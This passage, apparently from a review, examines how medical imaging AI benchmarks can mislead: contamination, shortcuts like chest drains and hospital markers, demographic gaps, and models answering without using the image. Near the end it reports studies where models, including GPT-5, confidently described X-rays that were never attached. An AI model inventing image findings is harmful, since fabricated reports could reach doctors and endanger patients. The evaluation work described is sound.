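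Bouaziz and colleagues also tested whether the image vectors contain traces of where an image came from. They trained a simple classifier to predict two folder names in the OpenI files from the vectors, and tested it on different patients or studies. It succeeded, so the models had encoded something about the source. However, OpenI has no verified hospital labels, and the folders may reflect only how someone organised the files, so Bouaziz and colleagues do not claim that the model can identify hospitals. Of the three methods they tried for removing the signal, the most effective also reduced diagnostic performance the most.

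The study also used only one training dataset and one external dataset, and records of some settings and individual runs no longer exist.

### Models trained on web data

General models are trained on billions of web images, and no one can fully list those images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that the developers of CLIP, a general image-text model, found overlaps of up to 21.5% between its training data and their test sets. OpenCLIP's developers used perceptual hashes and estimated an overlap of 1% to 5%. These test sets contained mostly everyday photographs.

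Medical images also reach the web through scientific papers. BiomedCLIP was trained on figures and their captions, and if a figure reproduces a ChestX-ray14 image, its caption might give the diagnosis. Akhtar and colleagues think it is impossible to certify that such a model has not seen a given image. Possible exposure does not guarantee a good score, since OpenCLIP's tuberculosis AUC in their tests was between 0.53 and 0.62 on all four datasets.

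When the training data are unknown, researchers can look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. Xu and colleagues tested whether models give a higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in 10,000 random orders. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a collection of medical image questions, five medical and general models, including CheXagent and MedGemma, gave the published order a higher probability, but BLIP-2 did not.

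Such tests need a control like BLIP-2, without which Xu and colleagues would have reported contamination that they could not support. On another benchmark, BLIP-2 also preferred the published order, probably because the questions were grouped by source figure. Two other detectors, which look for answers that are unusually easy for a model to predict, flagged BLIP-2 about as strongly as CheXagent.

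### Hidden test sets

The most direct remedy is a test set that nobody outside the organising team can download. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers submit their models to an isolated server that limits the number of submissions, and that organisers keep part of the test data permanently private. ReXrank already includes a private test set, ReXGradient, alongside public datasets.

A test set can overlap with training data even when its labels are hidden. The images in the 2018 RSNA competition were already public in ChestX-ray14, along with labels mined from their radiology reports. A competitor could have trained on the test images without seeing the competition's labels.

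A test set can also lose its independence when developers use its results to change a model. The team that trained MedScope-4B in the study of erased lesions evaluated earlier versions on its main test and four external datasets and changed the training in response, without recording how many times. The team therefore added 76 cases from unused patients and 316 from four other datasets, and ran no model on either set until the final version was fixed.

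For models that already exist, the next best option is data released after their training. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* treats two chest X-ray collections as unseen, but only TAIX-Ray came out after all the models the paper compares. This protection is temporary because new data soon become training data. Even a hidden test set would favor models that had learned the hospital's reporting style if the hospital's other reports were public.

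## Signals other than the disease: chest drains, hospitals and patient groups

A model can score well on patients outside its training data without detecting the disease, by relying on a shortcut, a signal that correlates with the label in the dataset but is not the disease. The best-known shortcut on chest X-rays is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert through the chest wall to let out the air of a pneumothorax. Most patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so a model that relies on drains mostly finds cases that doctors already know about.

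### A program that sees only drains

Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with a pneumothorax. Of those 100 patients, 80 have a chest drain. Of the 900 without a pneumothorax, 45 also have a drain for another reason, such as removing fluid. A program flags every image with a drain and ignores the lungs.

| Patients | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 80 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 0 |
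| No pneumothorax, drain | 45 | 45 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 855 | 0 |

When a score takes only two values, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here it is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875, about the same as the 0.88 that MedCLIP reached for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR. Yet the program misses all 20 untreated patients, the only ones for whom an alarm would give clinicians new information. Comparing just those 20 with the 900 negatives gives an AUC of 0.475.

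Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a milder version of this in a real classifier trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist looked through the classifier's errors, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and labelled the drains in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall.

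They report that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. That figure is hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If the cases with and without drains were compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC would be 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91. A share of about 60% would fit better, and the manual labels that Pedersen and colleagues used later show drains in 1,692 of 2,665 cases, or 63%.

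The gap of 0.17 probably overstates the effect of the shortcut. Doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces and watch small ones, so the untreated cases may also be harder to see.

### Hospitals and scanners

A model can also learn which hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the NIH, including one classifier trained on both sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images.

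| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |
| Pooled set, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The pooled AUC is higher than the AUC at either hospital. In many of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from the NIH, so a model can rank the pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

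Zech and colleagues isolated the effect by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals. With 5% prevalence at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are imprecise, but the pooled AUC clearly rose with the imbalance.

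A separate network identified which hospital the image came from for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place to show left and right, but on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished between images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

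Scanners can have a similar effect within one hospital. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of MedCLIP's image encoder and tested them on PadChest, whose images come from two manufacturers' scanners.

| Finding | Prevalence, Philips | Prevalence, Imaging Dynamics | AUC, Philips | AUC, Imaging Dynamics | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 8.9% | 8.3% | 0.893 | 0.917 | 0.905 |
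| Pneumothorax | 0.72% | 0.04% | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

Cardiomegaly is about equally common in images from both makes of machine, and the combined AUC lies between the AUCs for each make. Pneumothorax is about 20 times as common in images from the Philips machines, and the combined AUC is higher than the AUC for either make, as in Zech and colleagues' pooled test. Flagging every Philips image as pneumothorax, and no others, would give an AUC of 0.73. The evidence is limited because only four of the 82 pneumothoraces come from the Imaging Dynamics machines.

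Benchmarks that pool images from several hospitals have the same weakness. The zero-shot test of the CXR-LT 2026 competition has 79 images from the NIH and 305 from PadChest, and all three images with an infarction are from the NIH. A program that recognised only the source of each image would have an AUC of 0.90 for infarction.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early COVID-19 datasets were an extreme case because researchers often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with negatives from ChestX-ray14. The second used two Spanish collections from the same region. They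 trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both.

The AUCs fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other, according to *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation that includes this study. Taking positives and negatives from the same region was therefore not enough to prevent the problem.

Saliency maps highlighted the left and right markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive image and a negative one. The swap raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative image and lowered them about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This is strong evidence that the classifier used the markers, although the published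 example is a single pair of images.

Some shortcuts are invisible to the eye. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. It reports that these properties alone separated the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

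*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that evaluators rarely record sharpness or contrast, so comparing results by age, sex or scanner will not reveal this kind of failure. Evaluators can instead group the images by the model's internal features and look for groups with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% of images in the low-error group. The method worked less well on their bone X-rays.

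### Drains and vision-language models

A vision-language model can learn to associate chest drains with pneumothorax from the reports it is trained on. Radiologists often mention the two together, and contrastive training matches each image to the whole report. The embedding of an image with a drain can therefore be close to that of the word "pneumothorax" even after the pneumothorax has resolved.

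Sourget and colleagues tested their six contrastive models for this effect, using ChestX-ray14 images with and without drains. Five models had an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve that was 0.09 to 0.30 higher on the images with drains. The abstract states that all six did worse without drains, but the results section makes an exception for CXR-CLIP. That model had ranked pneumothorax no better than chance on MIMIC-CXR, so the exception is not evidence that it is robust.

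Some of the gap comes from prevalence, which still affects the adjusted area. Pedersen and colleagues' counts for the same test images give a pneumothorax prevalence of 13.9% with drains and 7.3% without. With the score pattern used earlier to illustrate this metric, a model with an AUC of 0.95 in both groups would have adjusted areas of 0.76 with drains and 0.69 without. This difference of 0.07 could explain most of a gap of 0.09, but not one of 0.30.

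Pedersen and colleagues compared AUCs instead, which do not depend on prevalence in this way. Their classifier on MedCLIP's image encoder scored slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). They trained it on ChestX-ray14's pneumothorax labels, whereas Sourget and colleagues' test was zero-shot.

A model that relies on drains can still show a small gap between these groups. Both teams appear to have split the negative images by drain as well as the positive ones. If so, the drain cannot help to rank images within either group, because all of them have one or none do. The program that uses only drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in each group and a gap of zero, despite its overall AUC of 0.875.

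Comparing across the groups is more informative:

1. Calculate the AUC for treated pneumothoraces against negatives without a drain. A drain detector scores 1.
2. Calculate the AUC for untreated pneumothoraces against negatives with a drain. A drain detector scores 0.
3. Compare the two. The more the model relies on drains, the larger the difference, although harder untreated cases also add to it.

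MedCLIP's overall AUC of 0.839 in this test cannot replace that comparison. The drain labels mark a drain in 63% of the images with a pneumothorax and 46% of the others, so a program that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.59 here. Moderate reliance on drains would hardly change the overall AUC, and heavy reliance would lower it.

The drain labels are a weak point in both studies. People labelled drains in the images with a pneumothorax, but a neural network labelled them in the images without one. The network found drains in 10,494 of those 22,931 images, an implausibly high number, and may be mistaking other tubes and lines for drains. It also misses some drains. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images that it had labelled as having no drain and saw one in three of them. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors mix images with and without drains and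 can hide a real gap between the two groups.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers more direct evidence, though for ordinary image classifiers. It reports that the classifiers consistently predicted a higher probability of pneumothorax for images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This held for both sexes and in both datasets.

Another option is a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, so that detecting drains alone gives an AUC of 0.5 for pneumothorax. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does this with CheXpert and SIIM-ACR, a pneumothorax competition dataset. CheXpert has no drain labels, so the researchers trained a drain classifier, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and kept only the images it was most confident about. This reduces labelling errors but may leave out patients whose drains are hard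 to see.

### Other findings and masked lungs

A second disease can also act as a shortcut. Suppose 60% of patients with pneumonia have a pleural effusion, compared with 20% of other patients. A model that detects only effusions would have an AUC of (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70 for pneumonia. Calculating the pneumonia AUC separately for patients with and without an effusion would reveal the shortcut, because the model would score 0.5 in both groups.

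Kittler and colleagues tried to reduce this effect when they refined CheXzero to detect pneumothorax. Their training set combined all the pneumothorax images in MIMIC-CXR with up to 4,000 images of each of the other findings, chosen so that the finding appeared alone. On VinDr-CXR, the AUC for atelectasis, which often occurs with pneumothorax, rose from 0.69 to 0.77. The AUC barely changed for pneumonia and consolidation, which occur with pneumothorax least often.

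They interpret the rise as better separation of findings that occur together. But the training also taught the model to recognise atelectasis directly, so the improvement may have little to do with co-occurrence. The baseline is uncertain too, because another table in the same paper gives CheXzero's atelectasis AUC as 0.72.

Evaluators can also hide the lungs and see how well the model still performs. Sourget and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which models classified chest X-rays well with the lungs masked out. Good performance without the lungs would be strong evidence of a shortcut for pneumothorax, but not for cardiomegaly, because the heart is still visible.

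### Patient groups

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, measured how often CheXzero underdiagnoses different groups of patients. For a specific finding, the underdiagnosis rate is the share of positive patients whom the model called negative. For the "No Finding" label, it is the share of patients with disease whom the model called healthy.

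On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero's AUC was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings, comparable to or better than radiologists' performance. However, its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. On MIMIC-CXR, it was more likely to wrongly label women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy. Among women, the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

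Three details weaken these results:

- The MIMIC-CXR analysis covers nearly the whole dataset, on which CheXzero was trained, so most of its images are training images.
- Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the CheXpert comparisons. No rank test on 666 images could produce such a value. They probably tested the 1,000 bootstrap samples as if each were a separate observation, and the number of samples is the researchers' choice.
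- On PadChest, they report a 100-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults for tracheostomy tubes. The model must have missed every case in one group and none in the other, which suggests that at least one group had very few cases.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. That pattern can come from the threshold instead of from poorer ranking. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 and an AUC of 0.93 in older patients, and all its scores are half a standard deviation lower in younger patients. At the same threshold, it misses 30% of the younger patients' disease instead of 15%, and its false-alarm rate falls from 15% to 6%. The AUC is still 0.93 in each group, so comparing AUCs would not show that the younger patients are worse off.

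Yang and colleagues' result therefore does not conflict with that of Sourget and colleagues, who compared the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve of six models across patient groups. They found gaps between ages but smaller ones between sexes and races, except for Asian patients, few of whom had each finding. A fair comparison needs both the AUC and the error rates at the threshold in use.

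Differences between groups can also come from a different mix of cases. Suppose drains are present in 80% of men with a pneumothorax and 60% of women with one, and in 5% of everyone else. The program that detects only drains has an AUC of 0.875 for men and 0.775 for women, although it doesn't use the patient's sex. *Slicing Through Bias* therefore recalculates the AUCs for men and women on a test set with the same share of drains in both. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this idea by sampling the same combination of findings and labels for every group.

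Balanced data do not always remove the gap. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-ray Image Classification* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 NIH images, with equal numbers of younger and older men and women for almost every disease. After fine-tuning, one version of MedCLIP had an F1 of 71.1% for men under 60 and 52.0% for women under 60. Each group had only about 60 test images, so the margin of error on this 19-point gap is roughly 17 points. Sun and colleagues chose NIH images because they believed none of the models had been trained on them, but MedCLIP may have been trained on some through the RSNA set.

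The clearest drop in performance is for children, so an AUC from an adult test set is a poor guide to how well a model will work on them. *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for pneumonia on adults and children in Nanjing. The mean AUC fell from 0.81 for adults to 0.57 for children (the abstract gives the adult figure as 0.88). CheXzero fell from 0.79 to 0.53, and the best model, MAVL, from 0.95 to 0.81.

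### Information in the vectors and information in the score

Models often encode a patient's sex, age and race without being trained to. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's internal features and tested it on a balanced set of 480 MIMIC-CXR images. It identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists did only slightly better than chance on race.

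Such results show that the information is present, not that the model uses it to detect disease. An X-ray shows breast tissue and the shape of the ribcage, so any detailed description of the image would contain clues to the patient's sex. Sourget and colleagues, who make the same distinction, could predict sex from all six models' image vectors with a small neural network (AUC 0.86 to 0.97), but disease detection differed little between the sexes.

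Whether a patient's sex affects a zero-shot disease score also depends on how the model stores that information. The score depends on the image vector only through its similarity to two prompts, so it measures the vector along a single direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for the one direction that best separates two groups. For sex, Sourget and colleagues' linear probe had an AUC of 0.59 on MedCLIP and 0.98 on MedImageInsight. A zero-shot disease score from MedCLIP is therefore unlikely to differ much between men and women as whole groups, while one from MedImageInsight could if its prompts happened to measure along a direction close to the one that separates the sexes.

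Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by checking whether its score changes with the signal while the disease stays the same. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping markers, and *Slicing Through Bias* did so less directly by comparing patients with the same label. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used 127,118 CheXpert images to test whether a foundation model's features differed by sex and race, and then whether its disease detection differed between the same groups.

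### What an external test set catches

Testing on another hospital's images exposes a shortcut only if the link between the signal and the disease breaks there.

| Signal | Link with the disease at another hospital | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and image processing | Usually breaks | Images from another hospital |
| Scanner or department | May break | Separate AUCs for each scanner |
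| AP view | Often holds, because bedside patients are sicker | Separate AUCs for AP and PA images |
| Chest drain | Holds wherever doctors treat pneumothorax with drains | AUC for untreated patients |

The link between view and COVID-19 ran in opposite directions in DeGrave and colleagues' datasets. In the dataset built on ChestX-ray14, 26% of the images from the COVID-19 source were AP, compared with 40% of the negatives. In the Spanish dataset, the figures were 58% and 5%. Treating AP as a sign of COVID-19 would give an AUC of 0.43 on the first and 0.77 on the second. A classifier that learned this shortcut from the Spanish images would do worse on the American ones because of it, so the external test would reveal the problem. If both hospitals had X-rayed their COVID-19 patients at the bedside, the shortcut would have raised both scores.

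Zech and colleagues argue that a model that relies on common medical practice, such as treating a pneumothorax with a chest drain, may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. The program that detects only drains would keep its AUC of 0.875 at any hospital with similar patients, but it would find no pneumothoraces in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated.

To measure how a model would perform there, an evaluator needs untreated patients in the test set. ChestX-ray14 has 973 test images with a pneumothorax and no drain, enough for a precise AUC. First X-rays from an emergency department would be better, because they also include the right negatives, which are patients with chest pain or breathlessness but no pneumothorax.

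## Testing whether a model uses the image

A model can score well without using the X-ray, because the question alone can help predict the answer. Suppose a test asks 100 questions about pleural effusion, 80 of them for patients who have one, and 100 about rib fractures, 10 of them for patients who have one. A model that ignores the images and answers "yes" to every effusion question and "no" to every fracture question gets 170 of 200 right, or 85%. To measure how well the questions can be answered from their text alone, an evaluator can run a text-only control, a model that gets the question and no image. To test whether a particular model uses the image, the evaluator has to change the image and check whether the answers change.

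### Clues in the wording

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only control for ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions with the images removed. On the private test set, it outscored all the large multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 is unlikely to have memorised the test questions, because it was released about nine months before ReXVQA existed. But the radiologists, unlike the control, had not trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's own format. The result shows how predictable ReXVQA's answers are without the images, but not that the other models got their answers the same way.

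The answer options can also give clues to the correct answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images of many kinds. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the image, 54.0% without it, and 29.7% when they received only the answer options. In some questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers evened out the options in 306 such questions, accuracy with the image fell by 6.6 percentage points.

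A benchmark can also catch constant answers by asking two questions about the same image. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) pairs each question whose correct answer is yes with one whose correct answer is no, such as a question about a finding the image does not show. A pair counts as right only if the model answers both questions correctly. Nearly half of the 57,132 questions are about chest X-rays. GPT-4o scored 76.3% on single questions and 55.6% on pairs. A model with the same single-question score and independent errors would get 58% of pairs right, which accounts for most of the drop. The first version of LLaVA-Med scored 52.3% on single questions and 17.9% on pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so LLaVA-Med must often have given the same answer to both questions. Even a good score on pairs doesn't prove that a model uses the image, since it may answer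 no just because the finding in the question is rare.

### Swapping the X-ray for another patient's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question fixed and changed the image. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions of three kinds:

- 452 ask about a finding that has a radiologist's box in MS-CXR. The finding is present in all of them.
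- 1,400 come from MIMIC-CXR, with 50 patients who have the finding and 50 who don't for each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal X-rays.
- 696 quote a sentence from a report and ask whether it describes the X-ray accurately. In 576 of them the sentence contains an inserted error.

The evaluation covers eight systems with public weights. Five are multimodal, and two are text-only controls, the better of which is MedGemma-27B run without images. The eighth receives the X-ray but no text. It applies a simple classifier for each finding to the output of the RAD-DINO image encoder.

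For one test case, take a patient with a pneumothorax and the question "Is pneumothorax present in this chest X-ray?" The model answers "yes", which is correct. The researchers then replace the X-ray with one from another patient who also has a pneumothorax, and the answer should stay "yes". Next they use an X-ray from a patient without one, and the answer should change to "no". Two rates summarise this over all the questions that a model originally answered correctly:

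- The stability rate is the share of correct answers that stay the same after a swap to a patient with the same label.
- The flip rate is the share of correct answers that change after a swap to a patient with the opposite label.

Neither rate means much alone. A model that always answers "yes" has a stability rate of 100% and a flip rate of 0%. One that picks "yes" or "no" by coin toss has 50% for both. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore subtract the share of answers that change under the same-label swap from the flip rate. The result is zero for both models. If 25 of 100 correct answers change under the same-label swap and 50 change under the opposite-label swap, the difference is 50 − 25 = 25 points.

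| System | Input | Stability rate | Flip rate | Difference | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | Question only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 |
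| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |
| RAD-DINO classifiers | Image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 (1,852 questions) |

(The differences can be slightly off the other two columns because they use only questions answered under both swaps.)

LLaVA-Med gave only "yes" answers, whatever the X-ray showed. The researchers ran a converted copy of the model and did not check it against the original software, so a fault in the setup is possible. However, LLaVA-Med also gave constant answers in the pneumonia test of small models described earlier. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so its answers varied with the image but did not track the finding.

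The three other multimodal models kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label. This doesn't show that those answers came from the question's wording, because the RAD-DINO classifiers (last row of the table) never receive the question and still kept 40% of theirs. Even a system that relies entirely on the image will fail to flip its answer when it misreads the second X-ray or when that X-ray's label is wrong. The fair comparison for the three models' flip rates of 48% to 54% is therefore the classifiers' 59.5%, which makes the three look more like models that read X-rays poorly than models that ignore them.

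A flip can also overstate how well a model reads the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays only on the label, so a different view or a chest drain could have changed the answer. Every system stayed in the same group when they restricted the analysis to swaps between X-rays of the same view. The groups also held in a second test on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, where the three models and the classifiers flipped 50% to 69% of their correct answers.

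### Balanced accuracy and the text-only control

The control scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the models that received the X-ray. On the 452 questions where the finding is always present, it scored 91.8%, which was 4.5 points higher than Gemma, the best multimodal system. Always answering "yes" would score 100% on these questions, and the control answered "yes" to 92.6% of all the questions about findings. On the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions, where slightly more than half the answers are "no", the control scored 46.4%.

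The two weakest models are also easy to beat, since always answering "no" would score 52.0% on the full set. The control's 55.3% excludes the questions it declined to answer, most of them sentence questions for which it asked to see the image. Counting the declined questions as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%.

Balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) doesn't reward a model for always giving the more common answer. Among the 1,852 questions that name a finding, the finding is present in 1,102 and absent in 750, so always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of 59.5%. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, as for any constant answer. The control's accuracy on these questions was 57.5% and its balanced accuracy 49.4%. Balanced accuracy can't be calculated for the 452 MS-CXR questions alone, because the finding is present in all of them.

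Lotfinia and colleagues' main comparison used the 1,976 questions that need the image to answer. Gemma had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% and the control 53.0%, a gap of 10.4 points (95% interval 7.9 to 12.9). Qwen led the control by 7.7 points and MedGemma-1.5 by 4.6. So these models do get some information from the X-ray, though less than the image-only classifiers, which led the control by 16.5 points. The advantage comes from the questions about findings. On the report sentences, Gemma and Qwen were about 29 points more accurate than the control, but their balanced accuracy was not significantly different from the control's. Most of those sentences contain an error, so a model can gain accuracy there by answering "no" more often.

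Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists had the advantage of seeing images 512 pixels wide, while the systems saw images 224 pixels wide. The systems' main weakness was false alarms. Those that used the image had specificity 14 to 35 points lower than the radiologists'.

On another set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, the ranking reversed. LLaVA-Med scored 100% and the text-only control 83.8%, while three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. An evaluation that used only such cases could rank a model with no access to the X-ray above radiologists.

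### Taking the image away

One way to test this is to remove the X-ray, but the result depends on how the model responds without it. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 then answered "no" to every question about a finding that they answered at all. Gemma often declined to answer, saying that the picture contained no chest. The models therefore kept only the correct answers that had been "no" with the real X-rays, between 25% and 41% of all their correct answers. Their accuracy in this condition depends on the share of questions whose correct answer is "no", and it does not show how they use a real X-ray.

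In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from quiz questions published by the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. The questions cover many kinds of image besides X-rays. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* ones, so most of the *JAMA* questions must be answerable from the text. The researchers then picked 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed need the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing.

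Without images, GPT-5 got some questions right by using the incorrect answer options as clues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four incorrect options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20%. The model had apparently learned which answers tend to appear with particular questions and alternatives. When the image was included, the same replacement raised its accuracy to 90.9%.

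Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a formerly wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this drop as brittle reliance on learned associations, but it is about equally good evidence that the model uses the image. A model that ignored the image would keep choosing the old answer and score close to zero. GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time, so it did use the image in many of these questions. Some of the replacement images may also have been harder to read than the originals, which could explain part of the drop.

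Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions about images that they never attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a complete report of normal findings. If an upload fails in a hospital system, such a report could reach a doctor with no sign that the image was missing.

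The same researchers divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes correct guesses. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, such as the radiology set VQA-RAD, a model that is right 70% of the time with the image and guesses at random without it keeps 50/70, or 71%, of its score, even though it gets no information from the wording of the questions.

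GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it left out the image without saying so. A text-only control that asks the model to guess may therefore underestimate how well models can do on a benchmark without seeing the images.

Asadi and colleagues suggest filtering benchmarks by discarding every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the order of the models in two of them. The filter also discards lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, it would remove about half the questions by chance. The remaining questions are biased towards those whose wording points to a wrong answer. On the filtered microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the image, less than guessing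 would give. Text-only accuracy on Wang and colleagues' filtered set of 1,000 questions was similarly low, at 5.2%. Filtered benchmarks can rank the models used in the filtering, but the scores are hard to interpret as levels of ability.

### Blacking out the finding

Swaps and removals change the whole image. To test whether an answer depends on the finding itself, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the radiologist's box with a black rectangle in the 452 MS-CXR cases. As controls, they put a same-sized rectangle in a far corner of the X-ray or at a matched position, usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed.

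| System | Finding covered | Corner covered | Matched position covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO classifiers | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Covering the finding changed more answers than covering another region, so these systems make some use of the marked area. Most answers did not change, though, and the most accurate system changed the fewest. There are several reasons not to treat an unchanged answer as proof that a model ignored the disease:

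- Evidence often remains outside the rectangle. Fluid in both lungs shows on both sides, and in 176 of the 452 cases the same finding had another box that stayed visible.
- The boxes are imprecise. Two radiologists rated 120 of them, and judged only 58 and 47 to cover the main location of the finding. For edema, each accepted at most one box per sample.
- A rectangle can leave a clue behind. A box drawn tightly around an enlarged heart still shows how large the heart is, which may be why covering it changed only 1% of the classifiers' correct answers and 3% of Qwen's.
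- Radiologists also answer from what is left. On 100 X-rays with a finding, covering the box changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The three multimodal models fell in between, at 20.5% to 27.7%.

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because black rectangles don't occur in training data and a model may react to the strange image rather than to the missing evidence. The matched control corrects for this, but when a finding is on both sides, the control can also hide real evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore used only the swaps to sort the systems.

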